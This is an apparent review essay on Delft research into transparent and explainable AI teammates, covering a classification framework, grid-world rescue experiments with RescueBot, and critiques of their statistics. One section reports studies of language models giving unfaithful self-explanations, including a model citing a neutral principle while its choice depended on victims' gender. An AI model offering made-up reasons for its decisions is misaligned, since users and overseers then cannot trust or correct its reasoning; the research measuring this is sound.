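# Mark Neerincx and Ruben Verhagen on explainable and personalized communication in human-agent teams

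## AI teammates and how the Delft researchers study them

Human-agent teaming is a field of research on people and AI agents working together towards a common goal. Much of it concerns what the agent should tell the person. For example, if a robot searching a burning building with a firefighter turns towards the kitchen, it could say nothing, send a message that it is going there, or add that its sensors show two people trapped there. Each addition gives the firefighter more information, but also more to read during the search.

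On 13 May 2025 the fire brigade of Limburg-Noord, in the Netherlands, used its exploration and extinguishing robot at a fire for the first time. A person steered it remotely into a large shop where hazardous substances made it too dangerous for firefighters to enter. Verhagen (2026) reports in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* that the brigade would eventually like a more autonomous robot, because remote steering gets harder in poor visibility and adds to the workload of people who are already busy. An operator who steers a robot knows why it turned left, but if the robot picks its own route, the operator needs another way to find out.

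Ruben Verhagen defended his doctoral dissertation, *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, at Delft University of Technology on 2 April 2026. Mark Neerincx, a professor at Delft who also works at the Dutch research organisation TNO, supervised it, and Myrthe Tielman of Delft co-supervised. The three had published together since 2021, starting with a framework for classifying AI systems by what people can know of them. Two experiments followed. In the paper on the first, *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style* (2022), the three credit Verhagen with the main design, running the experiment, analysing the data and most of the writing. Neerincx and Tielman supervised this work and edited the text. Two Delft students, Can Parlar and Marin Vogel, were also co-authors of the paper on the second experiment, *Personalized Agent Explanations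 for Human-Agent Teamwork* (2023). Parlar had already worked on one of its ideas, fitting the explanations to how well the person performs, in a bachelor's project that Verhagen supervised, *Tailoring Agent Explanations According to Human Performance on Human-AI Teamwork* (2022).

### Teams, agents and explanations

Verhagen defines a human-agent team as at least one person and one AI agent collaborating towards a common goal. This definition is wide enough to include both a robot that moves rubble and a program that only gives advice. In *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, Verhagen, Neerincx and colleagues (2025) add two conditions for calling an interaction teamwork. What each party does and achieves must depend to some degree on the other, and the machine must be able to act independently and on its own initiative. The boundary is still a little blurry, because the same paper gives the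 teleoperation of a robot as an example of human-machine teaming, while the dissertation treats the teleoperated fire robot as a tool and not yet a teammate.

The vocabulary also shifts between publications, from "agent" to "robot" to "machine". Verhagen uses these words for the same thing, except that a robot has a body and a software agent has none. (Even this exception is loose in practice. The "robot" in the 2022 experiment was a figure on a computer screen.)

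Explainable AI, or XAI, is research on making the behaviour and reasoning of AI systems understandable to people. Verhagen divides it into two branches. Data-driven XAI explains the output of machine-learning models. If a neural network labels a camera image as showing a person, a data-driven explanation might point to the parts of the image that most influenced the result. Goal-driven XAI explains why agents act as they do. A goal-driven explanation might be that a fire robot is going to the kitchen because it has detected two people there (a belief) and is meant to bring everyone out (a goal). A real fire robot would probably need both kinds of explanation, since its belief about the kitchen may itself come from an image classifier. The Delft studies are about the goal-driven branch.

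Beliefs and goals suit such explanations because people already make sense of an agent's behavior by ascribing mental states to it, much as they would with a person. Verhagen argues that without an explanation, they may ascribe the wrong ones. A firefighter who sees the robot turn might wrongly conclude that it has detected a fire in the kitchen and stay out, even though help is needed there.

The 2023 paper divides the explanation process into three phases, following earlier work by Neerincx. In the generation phase, the system derives an explanation from whatever produces its behaviour, for instance by working out which features of the situation led to a decision. The communication phase covers both the content of the explanation and its form, such as text, speech or images. The reception phase concerns how well the user understands the explanation. Only studies with users can measure this,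 and according to Verhagen fewer than 1% of studies in explainable AI test empirically whether the explanations work.

The two Delft experiments focus on the later phases of explanation. They vary what the agent communicates and measure the effects on the person and the team. Generating explanations matters less here because the agent follows rules the researchers wrote. These rules make it easier to isolate the effects of communication, but the experiments cannot show whether an agent with less orderly internal workings, such as one built on a large neural network, could explain its behavior as faithfully.

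### How teammates depend on each other

What the firefighter needs to hear also depends on how much the firefighter's and the robot's work depend on each other. If the robot searches the ground floor and the firefighter the first floor, and each brings out whoever they find, the robot's turn towards the kitchen hardly matters to the firefighter. If the robot can find victims but cannot carry them, the turn matters a great deal.

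The Delft researchers use the account of interdependence in *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014), a method for designing robots as teammates. The account defines capacity as all the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources (such as time or battery power) that one needs to do an activity competently alone. A party that lacks some of that capacity is dependent. Interdependence is the set of relationships through which the parties manage these dependencies in a joint activity. These relationships can be hard or soft.

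Hard interdependence is required because one party lacks the capacity to do a task and will fail without another's help. Verhagen and colleagues give the example of a drone that explores a disaster site but cannot transport the victims it finds. Soft interdependence is optional because both parties could manage alone, but working together is faster, safer or more reliable. In a rescue, a person and a robot might each be able to carry a victim alone but do it faster together.

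In this account, dependencies create further dependencies, some of which require communication. Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a blind person who relies on a guide dog and therefore needs to control where the dog leads. The same happens with the drone. Because it cannot carry victims, a person has to, and that person now needs to know where the drone found them. The drone's hard dependence on a person for physical work has made the person depend on the drone for information.

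Much of the ordinary talk in a team is also soft interdependence. Johnson and colleagues give examples such as "I'm running late" and "Watch your step", which nobody strictly needs for the job. Their impression is that great teams often differ from good ones in how well they handle such optional help. They base this on experience rather than an experiment, but it gives a reason to expect more from a robot that volunteers information than from one that only sends a message when it is stuck.

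Johnson and colleagues derive three requirements for the design of a robot from interdependence. The robot should be observable, so that others can see its status and what it knows about the team, the task and the surroundings. It should be predictable enough for others to rely on its actions when they plan their own. It should also be directable, so that others can influence what it does with anything from a suggestion to a command. All three requirements apply in both directions, so the robot must also be able to take account of the person. In the building, the firefighter should be able to see that the robot is heading for the kitchen, have a fair idea of what it will do there, and be able to send it to the basement instead.

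Explanations can help with the first two of these, but Johnson and colleagues warn that too much information can be as big a problem as too little. They advise designers to aim for enough to support the relationships at hand. The 2022 experiment set out to measure how much is enough, and whether that changes when the teammates depend on each other more.

### A rescue mission on a grid

Researchers on human-agent teams often work with simulations, because studying firefighters and robots in real fires is slow and expensive, and nobody can repeat the same fire with a robot that communicates more. Both Delft experiments use MATRX (Human-Agent Teaming Rapid Experimentation), a Python software package. Its makers, van der Waa and Haije (2023), write in *MATRX* that research groups each build and maintain their own small tasks, which makes results hard to compare. They offer the package as a shared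 set of team tasks and a quick way to make new ones.

The Delft version is a search and rescue mission on a two-dimensional grid, seen from above. Walls and doors divide the grid into areas. The victims in these areas are red if critically injured, yellow if mildly injured and green if healthy. The team has to find the injured and carry them to a drop zone within a time limit, leaving the healthy where they are. The participant steers a human figure with the keyboard. Their teammate, RescueBot, is a rule-based agent that moves and makes decisions on its own.

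In the 2022 version, RescueBot follows simple rules. If it does not have the location of the next victim to rescue, it goes to the closest unsearched area and searches it cell by cell, storing the location of every victim it finds. If the participant reports being on the way to that area, RescueBot goes to the next closest one. If the participant has already reported finding the victim, RescueBot goes to the reported area and searches it. It can detect walls and doors at any distance, but victims only from one cell away, and it carries one victim at a time. The researchers also made RescueBot slower than the human figure, because a perfect agent would have pushed scores so close to the maximum that differences between conditions could disappear.

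The two communicate through a chat window beside the map. RescueBot sends written messages, and the participant answers by pressing buttons, which saves them from typing during a rescue. For example, they can press one to report which area they are going to search or where they have found a victim.

Such a world gives the researchers control over their experiments. To make the team more interdependent, they can take away one of RescueBot's abilities or place obstacles that one party cannot remove alone. In the 2023 experiment, person and agent had to carry critically injured victims together. The researchers can also change the agent's messages without changing anything else about it. In 2022 they compared, among other styles, a transparent RescueBot that disclosed what it was doing with an explainable one that also gave reasons. All versions searched and rescued by the same rules, so any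 difference in participants' trust could not be due to how the agent moved.

The drawback of the grid world is that it differs greatly from a real fire. A participant at a computer is in no danger, and the agent never misreads a smoky camera image. Verhagen tested mostly laypeople, partly because it is hard to recruit enough firefighters, and presents the findings as insights into teamwork in general that experts can check later. That seems fair. The results are best read as evidence about how people respond to a teammate's messages while they are busy, and only indirectly as advice to a fire brigade.

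### Measuring trust, workload and awareness

The software can record some of what happens in the grid world, such as how many victims the team rescued, but measuring the participant's mental state requires other instruments.

Both experiments measure trust with a questionnaire from *Metrics for Explainable AI* by Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018). People rate eight statements on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The statements include that the tool works well, that its outputs are very predictable, and that the respondent is wary of it. Most of them come from an older scale for drivers learning to use cruise control. Hoffman and colleagues argue that their version is reliable because it largely overlaps with scales that others had tested, which is weaker evidence than a test of the new scale itself.

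The questionnaire measures the trust people report. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) distinguishes this perceived trust from demonstrated trust, which shows in behaviour, and notes that researchers have paid more attention to perceived trust. The 2022 experiment also measured some demonstrated trust by logging how often participants found a victim and left the rescue to RescueBot. A high trust score is not necessarily good, because an explanation that raised trust in an unreliable robot would do harm. Hoffman and colleagues want users to trust a system where it deserves trust and mistrust it where it does not, and they recommend measuring trust repeatedly because it changes with experience.

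Workload is the mental, physical and time demand a person experiences during a task. Researchers usually measure it with the Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart developed at NASA in the 1980s as a paper questionnaire. People rate the task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, and their own performance, effort and frustration. NASA's official procedure weights the ratings before combining them, but in 2022 the Delft researchers used the "raw" variant, an unweighted average on a scale from 0 to 100.

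Situation awareness, what a person knows about the current situation, is harder to measure by asking people how well informed they feel, because people usually don't know what they have missed. The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which only the 2022 experiment used, tests this knowledge directly. The experimenter freezes the simulation at a random moment, normally with the display blanked out, and asks factual questions. The Delft researchers asked where the agent, RescueBot, was at that moment, which victims it had found and what it was doing. They then scored the answers by comparing them with the true state of the simulated world.

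*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) describes the technique as highly intrusive because it interrupts participants. It may also have led the Delft participants to watch the robot more closely than a firefighter with other things to do would, because they had met the questions in a practice round and knew to expect them.

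## The 2021 framework for classifying AI systems

The Delft researchers needed to define "transparent" and "explainable" before they could compare a transparent robot with an explainable one, but published definitions did little to distinguish the two. In *A Two-Dimensional Explanation Framework to Classify AI as Incomprehensible, Interpretable, or Understandable*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2021) collected definitions of transparency, interpretability, explainability and understandability. For each term, they found at least one definition that amounted to how understandable the system is to people. One definition of interpretability, for example, was the ability to explain something in understandable terms.

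Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) had already complained in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* about the "interchangeable misuse" of interpretability and explainability, and had offered their own definitions. Verhagen and colleagues object that these definitions still leave the terms unclear, because the same survey first treats interpretability as a passive characteristic of a model and later as an ability to explain. This matters for experiments because if one study finds that "transparency" raises trust and another finds that it doesn't, nobody can compare them without knowing whether participants saw only the robot's plans or also its reasons.

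### Four definitions and three classes

Verhagen and colleagues separate what a system does from what its user comes to know. These are the two dimensions in the title.

Transparency and explainability describe what the system does. A transparent system answers "what" questions by disclosing relevant elements of itself. Some of these are functional, such as its goals, beliefs, decisions and actions. Others are "outward", such as its intended users and its developers' reasons for building it. An explainable system also clarifies these elements, answering "how" and "why" questions by giving causes and relating one element to another.

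Interpretability and understandability describe the user's knowledge. Interpretability is how far users can assign their own meaning to the disclosed elements and draw their own explanations from them. Understandability is how well users know the disclosed and clarified elements and the relationships and dependencies between them. The two differ mainly in mental effort, since users who only interpret have to work out the connections themselves.

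A teammate may wrongly infer the reasons for a system's goal. Suppose a rescue robot discloses that it will save all children first. Its teammate might conclude that the area contains many children and few adults. If the robot adds that children are the most vulnerable, the teammate learns which norm lies behind the goal.

The three researchers call transparency and explainability active and objective, because a designer can program and reproduce a message without knowing who will read it. They call interpretability and understandability passive and subjective, because these depend on the user's state of mind and background knowledge. An experimenter can therefore vary what the system discloses and clarifies, then measure what the user knows.

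The two dimensions together yield three classes of AI system. The robot on its way to the kitchen can fall into any of them with the same sensors and the same decision, depending on what it tells the firefighter. If it sends no message, it is incomprehensible, because the firefighter sees it turn but knows neither what it has decided nor why. If it says that they should search the kitchen, it becomes interpretable, and the firefighter can guess that it has perceived something urgent there. If it adds that its sensors show two trapped people, it becomes understandable, because the firefighter now knows the belief that led to the decision. The classes build on each other, since a system has to disclose something before it can clarify it.

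### What a teammate can do with the knowledge

A firefighter who knows what a robot is about to do can act on that knowledge, so Verhagen and colleagues extend the framework with six properties that people might want in an artificial teammate and tie each property to one of its classes.

They argue that an interpretable system is already controllable and directable. Controllability is the extent to which users can change or overrule functional elements such as decisions. For example, once the robot has disclosed that it will search the kitchen, the firefighter can send it to the basement instead. Directability is the extent to which users can guide the system's actions. The firefighter might accept the robot's decision but tell it to go in first and check that the kitchen is safe.

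They say that contestability, predictability, traceability and verifiability also require clarification. A system is contestable if users can dispute its elements and their relations. For example, a firefighter who hears about the two people in the kitchen can ask about the trapped baby in the basement. It is predictable if users can estimate what it will decide or do next, such as that it will go wherever it perceives people. It is traceable if they can find the cause of a decision, which in the kitchen case is the sensor reading. It is verifiable if they can check that its elements and their relations make sense.

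I would expect this boundary to be softer in practice.

A firefighter who knows about the baby can object to the kitchen plan without hearing the reason for it, and one who has watched the robot enter the nearest unsearched room ten times can probably predict that it will do so again. Control also requires the robot to accept commands, not just send messages, and even a robot that never discloses anything can have a stop button.

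Verhagen and colleagues turn the framework into four claims for experiments to test:

1. Explainability gives users more knowledge of the system, or a more complete mental model of it, than transparency does.
2. More knowledge of the system improves collaboration and eventually team performance.
3. Transparency already makes a system controllable and directable, but not contestable, predictable, verifiable or traceable.
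4. Explainability makes a system contestable, predictable, verifiable and traceable.

The claim about knowledge needs testing. An explanation contains everything the bare disclosure does plus a reason, but people in the middle of a rescue may not read the longer message, or may forget it. The researchers propose testing this with SAGAT, using questions such as which room the agent will search next and why. For team performance, they suggest counting rescued victims or timing the task. The 2022 experiment later tested these first two claims. For the six properties in the extended framework, the researchers suggest asking participants to rate statements such as "I feel like I can predict the system's next action".

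### An earlier scheme with the same words

In *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017) had already classified AI systems as opaque, interpretable or comprehensible. Users of an opaque system cannot see how it gets from input to output. An interpretable system lets them study that process mathematically, for example by comparing the weights in a regression model. A comprehensible system produces symbols along with its output, usually words or pictures, which users can use to work out how the output relates to the input.

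They give the example of a doctor, who resembles a comprehensible system when talking to a patient and pointing to a few high-level indicators from the tests. The doctor is more like an interpretable system with colleagues, and can explain in technical terms how the symptoms and results lead to the diagnosis.

Doran and colleagues treat interpretable and comprehensible systems as separate improvements on opaque ones. A comprehensible system can still be opaque inside, and *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) calls such a system a "communicating black box". Verhagen and colleagues instead rank their classes on a single scale, where understanding implies interpretation. They point out that their work concerns goal-driven agents, while Doran and colleagues' scheme concerns data-driven AI.

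Doran and colleagues' 2017 scheme calls a system interpretable if users can inspect its mechanism, whereas the Delft framework only requires the system to disclose something they can understand. A robot that runs on an unreadable neural network and announces that it is going to the kitchen would be interpretable under the Delft framework but not under the 2017 scheme. The Delft paper was meant to clarify the vocabulary, but it gives "interpretable" another meaning, which is perhaps hard to avoid. The more serious problem is that the Delft classes, unlike those of 2017, don't show whether anyone can look inside the system to check its messages.

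### Who understands, and whether they are right

Two of the framework's four definitions for classifying AI systems are about users. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) also ties understanding to a person's cognitive capabilities and expertise. If a robot warns that it is leaving a room because the smoke layer is dropping, an experienced firefighter knows what follows from that, while a volunteer may not. The robot is then understandable to the experienced firefighter but only interpretable to the volunteer. A robot can also explain its decisions well while disclosing nothing about its design. Labelling the robot alone would therefore be misleading, because its class also depends on the user and the topic.

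Verhagen and colleagues use "verifiable" to mean that the system's reasoning can be informally checked for whether it is plausible and, in their words, "sounds valid". They explicitly exclude formal verification, which uses mathematical proof. Suppose the robot's sensors mistake two hot radiators for people. Its explanation for entering the kitchen would still sound valid, so a firefighter could verify it in this sense and walk into a burning room with no one to rescue.

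The three researchers also state that they consider only cases in which the user's understanding matches what is going on in the system, which leaves out users who wrongly believe they understand it. This is a reasonable simplification for a first framework, but it excludes a dangerous case. A firefighter who wrongly believes they understand the robot may monitor it less closely than one who knows they don't.

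With the proposed "I feel like I can" statements, that false confidence would count as a success. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that such ratings are not enough and that researchers should also test what people can do with an explanation. For example, participants can predict the agent's next action, pick its goal from a list, or say what would have to change for it to act differently. In the kitchen case, an experimenter could move the two people to the basement and ask participants where the robot will go. Participants who feel they understand the robot but don't would be more likely to answer incorrectly.

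### When the stated reason is not the real one

Even an attentive user can form a false understanding if the system gives a false reason. This is hardly a risk with the rule-based RescueBot. When it reports that it is going to an area because nobody has searched it yet, that is the rule that sent it there. A language model, however, generates its explanation as more text, which may not reflect what drove the answer.

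Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested how informative such explanations are in 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered questions with two possible answers, such as whether a described patient has heart disease, and explained its answers. The researchers then took a similar case from the same data, which differed in at most two features for most tasks, and asked a panel of five language models to predict the first model's answer, once without the explanation and once with it. If an explanation reveals what the answer depended on, it should make the new answer easier to predict.

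Their measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the panel is right 80% of the time without explanations and 84% with them, the gain is 0.04 / 0.20, or 20%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations helped. They also helped more than explanations by other models that gave the same answer, even stronger ones. This suggests that language models have at least some useful access to the processes that generate their outputs, contrary to the view in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) that self-explanations are "questionably faithful" partly because models lack this access.

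But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, which Mayne and colleagues define as leading all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between going straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It went straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men.

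Larger models might be more reliable, though the evidence is mixed. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were consistently better at proposing edits to an input that would change their own answer. Mayne and colleagues saw a similar trend in two open model families, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, but no clear trend among the proprietary models.

Nobody can therefore use the Delft framework to classify a language-model agent from its messages alone. An agent that gives a made-up reason is strictly not explainable, because the reason clarifies nothing about the system, but to the firefighter its message looks just like a true explanation. Someone would first have to check the agent's reasons against its behaviour in many related situations, much as Mayne and colleagues did. Their predictors were language models judging written cases, so it is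 still unknown how well busy people would do with the same explanations.

### From an imagined drone to a working robot

Verhagen and colleagues ended their paper by imagining a drone that helps a firefighter search for victims after an earthquake. Under time pressure or a high workload, the drone would disclose only what it is doing. It would add explanations when things are calmer or when the firefighter has an imprecise picture of how it works. The 2023 experiment took up the idea of adapting explanations to workload. Verhagen's dissertation also applied the two concepts to a physical robot and to moral decisions.

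The robot system, TEAMS (Transparent and Explainable Autonomy for Mapping and Searching), scores the places the robot could go next using 22 rules based on firefighters' knowledge, and proposes the best three. A chart shows how factors such as travel time and the distance to doors and victims affected the choice. The operator picks a destination, and the robot drives there by itself. Verhagen compared this with steering by joystick, in rooms built from moving boxes, with waste bins as victims and a blurred camera image in place of smoke. The four people who tried both systems appreciated TEAMS and crashed less with it (a median of 0.5 crashes against 3), but they found fewer victims (a median of 33% against 75%). Another 26 people, who only watched videos, rated TEAMS as more work and less usable. A firefighting expert who saw the same videos considered it an improvement over steering by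 camera in poor visibility.

Four people are too few to settle which system is better. The systems also differed in both the robot's autonomy and its explanations, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the explanations. Two of the four people said in interviews that they hardly used the chart that explained the proposals, which hints that the explanations may have contributed little.

The study of moral decisions better isolated the effect of the explanations. In a simulated fire, 72 participants worked with an agent that scored how morally sensitive each decision was, such as whether to send firefighters in for a critically injured victim. The agent made the less sensitive decisions itself and passed the others to the participant, who could always overrule this division. Everyone worked with a more and a less autonomous version. All participants saw the score, but some also saw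 how much each feature of the situation had contributed to it, and others also saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option. Verhagen found that participants overruled the agent more often when they saw the consequences, mainly to make decisions themselves. The explanations had no detectable effect on trust or on a combined measure of meaningful human control, the condition in which people remain in control of the agent and morally responsible for what it does.

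This result does not fit the framework neatly. The feature contributions were the agent's actual reasons for dividing the decisions as it did, yet participants who saw them overruled it about as often as those who saw only the score. The researchers had written the consequences by hand before the study, and the agent did not use them to divide the decisions. People contested the agent because of information about the fire, similar to the firefighter's knowledge that there is a baby in the basement.

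## The 2022 experiment on robot communication and interdependence

Verhagen and colleagues recruited 72 participants to test whether a robot that gives its reasons increases people's knowledge and helps the team. Each participant completed two missions with RescueBot. Most were between 25 and 34 and had a master's degree, and all played video games at least several times a year.

In each mission, the team had ten minutes to find eight injured victims among 20 healthy ones and bring them to a drop zone in a fixed order. In the mission with low interdependence, the participant and RescueBot each had four victims to rescue and their own drop zone, so they could mostly ignore each other. In the mission with high interdependence, they shared one drop zone and one list of eight victims. RescueBot also could no longer carry critically injured adults or tell injured boys from girls, and had to ask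 the participant for help with both.

### Four styles of communication

Each participant worked with one of four versions of RescueBot, which differed only in their messages. The silent version sent a message only when it needed help. The transparent version also reported its actions, findings and decisions, and the explainable version added a reason to each report. For example, when it found a critically injured adult, the transparent version wrote "You should pick up Y in X", where Y was the victim and X was the area. The explainable version added "because I am forbidden to carry critically injured adults".

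The adaptive version began like the explainable one, but it gave most reasons only once and afterwards sent the report alone. Messages about where it was heading always included a reason, such as which victim it was going to pick up. With less than five minutes left, it sent only the most crucial messages, because people under time pressure process information less thoroughly.

This second rule changed little. Of the 14 types of message that Verhagen and colleagues list, the adaptive robot dropped only two in the last five minutes, the ones saying that it was searching a whole area or carrying a victim to the drop zone. The adaptive style is therefore mostly a test of whether a robot should keep repeating its reasons.

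### Trust, understanding, workload and awareness

Trust was significantly higher for each of the three communicating robots than for the silent one. When the researchers ranked all 144 trust scores, two per participant, from lowest to highest, scores for the silent robot had an average rank of 33, compared with 84 to 88 for the other three. Participants rated how well they understood RescueBot only once, at the end of the session, and these ratings were also significantly higher for all three communicating robots than for the silent one. The explainable robot did not score significantly higher than the transparent one on either measure.

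The averages for workload and situation awareness were as follows:

| | Silent | Transparent | Adaptive | Explainable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (0–100), low interdependence | 39 | 35 | 34 | 30 |
| Workload (0–100), high interdependence | 45 | 39 | 37 | 37 |
| Situation awareness, low interdependence | 18% | 42% | 44% | 47% |
| Situation awareness, high interdependence | 56% | 59% | 69% | 71% |

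Reading more messages did not seem to burden the participants much. Workload did not differ significantly between the communication styles and was highest with the silent robot. Verhagen and colleagues concluded that a robot may not need to adapt to workload in this kind of task, although they tried such adaptation in 2023.

The lack of differences between the transparent and explainable robots is weak evidence that explanations add no benefit, because only 18 people worked with each version. With groups that small, a difference must be large, about one standard deviation, to have an 80% chance of being detected. The experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

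The awareness scores are the share of SAGAT questions that participants answered correctly. Most questions had five options, so the 18% score with the silent robot at low interdependence is about what people would get by guessing. At that level, participants scored significantly higher with each of the three communicating robots. At high interdependence, only the explainable robot led to significantly higher scores than the silent one, which the researchers present as an advantage of explanations. But scores with the adaptive robot were only two points lower than with the explainable one, so the results are weak evidence that repeating the reasons is better than giving them once. They also cannot show whether cutting messages under time pressure harms awareness, because both pauses for questions came before the last five minutes.

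### Reliance and team performance

Reliance was the share of victims that the participant found first but RescueBot rescued. It was significantly higher with the explainable robot than with the silent one, and higher with the adaptive robot than with the silent or transparent one. The explainable and transparent robots did not differ significantly.

The researchers compared the four communication styles in pairs, making six comparisons, but report no correction for multiple comparisons in the reliance results. With a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons, only the difference between the adaptive and silent robots remains significant. The claim that explanations increase reliance is therefore plausible but not well established.

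Verhagen and colleagues suggest that a difference in one message could explain the pattern. When the transparent robot was going to fetch a victim, it reported only the area it was moving to. The explainable and adaptive robots also said which victim they were going to pick up, so the participant could leave that victim to them and do something else. This explanation seems right, but it makes transparency and explainability harder to tell apart. Under the 2021 framework, a transparent system can disclose its goals, and a robot could name the victim it is going to fetch without explaining anything.

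Team performance was the average of three percentages: the time left, the victims rescued, and the victims delivered in the right order. Communication style had no significant effect on it. The silent robot's teams ranked lowest in both missions, so again there may have been an effect too small to detect.

The researchers then used a regression to test which other measures were associated with better performance. Each additional percentage point of situation awareness was associated with performance 0.10 points higher at low interdependence and 0.27 points higher at high interdependence. Lower workload and more messages from the participant were also associated with better performance, while trust and reliance did not contribute significantly.

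These slopes are small. At high interdependence, participants with the explainable robot scored 15 points higher on awareness than those with the silent one. Even if awareness directly caused performance, that difference would add only about four points to performance. Awareness may not be the cause, because someone who is good at the game might rescue victims quickly and also have attention left to watch the robot. The regression also treats each participant's two missions as if they came from different people, which tends to make the results look more certain than they are.

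### Was it interdependence or a weaker robot?

High interdependence lowered trust, reliance and team performance, and raised workload and situation awareness. But the researchers created high interdependence partly by making RescueBot less capable, and participants might trust a robot less simply because it cannot carry an adult. Verhagen and colleagues mention this possibility, and also suggest that people judge a robot more critically when they depend on it.

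The problem with reliance is how it was measured. If a participant found a critically injured adult at high interdependence, RescueBot could not rescue that victim, so the case counted as a lack of reliance however much the participant trusted the robot. At low interdependence, RescueBot was responsible for half of the victims from the start, which probably raised the measure. The drop in reliance is therefore weak evidence that people were less willing to rely on the robot. The comparisons between communication styles are sounder, since all four versions had the same limits.

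The awareness scores have a different problem because three of the eight questions differed between the two missions. At low interdependence, participants had to say what RescueBot would do next, which of their own victims it had found, and where it had found a particular victim. At high interdependence, they had to say which victims RescueBot had rescued, which it could not carry, and which it could not identify. The answers to the last two never changed during the mission, so those questions may have been easier.

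The questions also favoured the robots that gave reasons. The explainable robot's messages stated that it was forbidden to carry critically injured adults and that it could not tell injured children apart, which answered two questions worth 25 percentage points in total. The gap between the explainable and silent robots was only 15 points, so the explainable robot's advantage at high interdependence could come entirely from two sentences about its limits. A teammate should know those limits, but this would be a much narrower finding than better awareness in general.

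Verhagen concludes in the dissertation that interdependence influences how transparency and explanations affect teamwork. The awareness scores support this only weakly because the questions were changed, but two other results support it better. Participants sent more messages at high interdependence than at low, except when they worked with the silent robot. They also personally rescued a significantly larger share of the victims at high interdependence, but only with the silent robot and the transparent robot. The researchers speculate that explanations helped the other teams divide the work.

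### A recalculation of the understanding scores

The published result for perceived understanding seems to contain a counting error. The researchers ranked the scores and compared the average rank of each group. With 72 participants answering once, the highest possible rank is 72 and the average is 36.5. But the published average ranks are 33 for the silent robot, 74 for the transparent one, 90 for the adaptive one and 94 for the explainable one. Their overall average is 72.5, which is what 144 scores would give. The data probably had two rows per participant, one for each mission, with the same answer in both.

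Counting everyone twice makes a result look more certain than it is. The test used here, the Kruskal-Wallis test, measures how far the groups' average ranks lie from the overall average:

H = 12 / (N(N + 1)) × Σ nᵢ(Rᵢ − (N + 1)/2)²

N is the number of scores, nᵢ is the number of scores in group i, and Rᵢ is that group's average rank. Verhagen and colleagues report H = 48.3. Counting each person once gives average ranks of about 17, 37, 45 and 47 and lowers H to about 24.

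The conclusion still holds when the test is recalculated from the published ranks, which gives a highly significant H of 24 (p < 0.0001). After a Bonferroni correction, the differences from the silent robot have p-values of about 0.02 for the transparent robot, 0.0003 for the adaptive and 0.0001 for the explainable. The evidence that the transparent robot differs from the silent one is therefore noticeably weaker than published (p < 0.0005). The difference between the transparent and explainable robots remains far from significant.

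Chapter 3 of Verhagen's dissertation repeats the original ranks and the 48.3 without a correction. The scores are public in *Data underlying the research project* (2022), so anyone can rerun the test.

### How trust changes after bad advice

In 2024, Verhagen, Marcu and colleagues studied interdependence again in *The Influence of Interdependence on Trust Calibration in Human-Machine Teams*, this time with a robot that made a mistake. Trust calibration means adjusting trust in an agent over time towards the level its reliability warrants.

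Each of the 80 participants worked in one of four kinds of team. In the first, the participant and RescueBot could each do everything alone. In the second, RescueBot could only remove obstacles and the participant could only rescue victims. In the third, both could work alone, but acting together was four times faster. In the fourth, they had to do everything together.

Heavy rain hit the grid world three times during the mission. Anyone caught outside lost ten points and could not move until it stopped. RescueBot gave advice before each shower, and the first time it correctly told participants to take shelter. The second time it predicted light rain and told them to carry on, which was wrong, and it then apologised and explained the error. Its third piece of advice was correct again. Participants rated their trust on a five-point scale after each shower:

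| Team | After 1st advice (correct) | After 2nd (wrong) | After 3rd (correct) | Correlation of trust with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each can do everything alone | 3.91 | 3.24 | 3.69 | 0.42 |
| Each has its own tasks | 3.87 | 3.31 | 3.64 | 0.40 |
| Joint work optional | 4.19 | 3.13 | 3.53 | 0.60 |
| Joint work required | 4.14 | 3.01 | 3.73 | 0.69 |

Trust fell after the wrong advice in every team and then partly recovered. It remained significantly below its starting level only in the two kinds of team that worked jointly. The researchers also compared trust with the share of RescueBot's advice that had been correct so far, which was 100%, then 50%, then 67%. The correlation was highest in the teams that worked jointly, which the researchers take as a sign that joint work makes trust calibration more accurate.

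That conclusion seems too strong. The joint teams started with somewhat more trust, though not significantly more, and all four groups ended between 3.53 and 3.73. The joint teams did not recover fully partly because they had more trust to regain. The correlation also mainly reflects how clearly trust fell and recovered, so a group that reacts more strongly to an error tends to get a higher correlation, whether or not its reaction is appropriate. Nobody knows which trust score is appropriate for an agent whose advice is correct 67% of the time. The kind of team also made no significant difference to how often participants followed the good advice and ignored the bad.

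In the 2024 data, the teams that had to do everything together started with slightly more trust than the independent ones, which suggests that depending on a robot does not lower trust by itself. This makes it more likely that participants in 2022 trusted RescueBot less at high interdependence because it could do less, although the two tasks differ in other ways too.

### When explanations did improve knowledge

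Researchers at TNO found a clearer benefit of explanations in a similar grid world. In *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That, Dave*, Schadd, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues (2022) studied teams of one person and two agents that could ask each other to take over tasks. The teams repaired damage on a naval ship in one mission and rescued victims from collapsed buildings in the other. Each participant did one mission with agents that explained their requests and refusals and the other with agents that did not. The researchers analysed data from 36 people.

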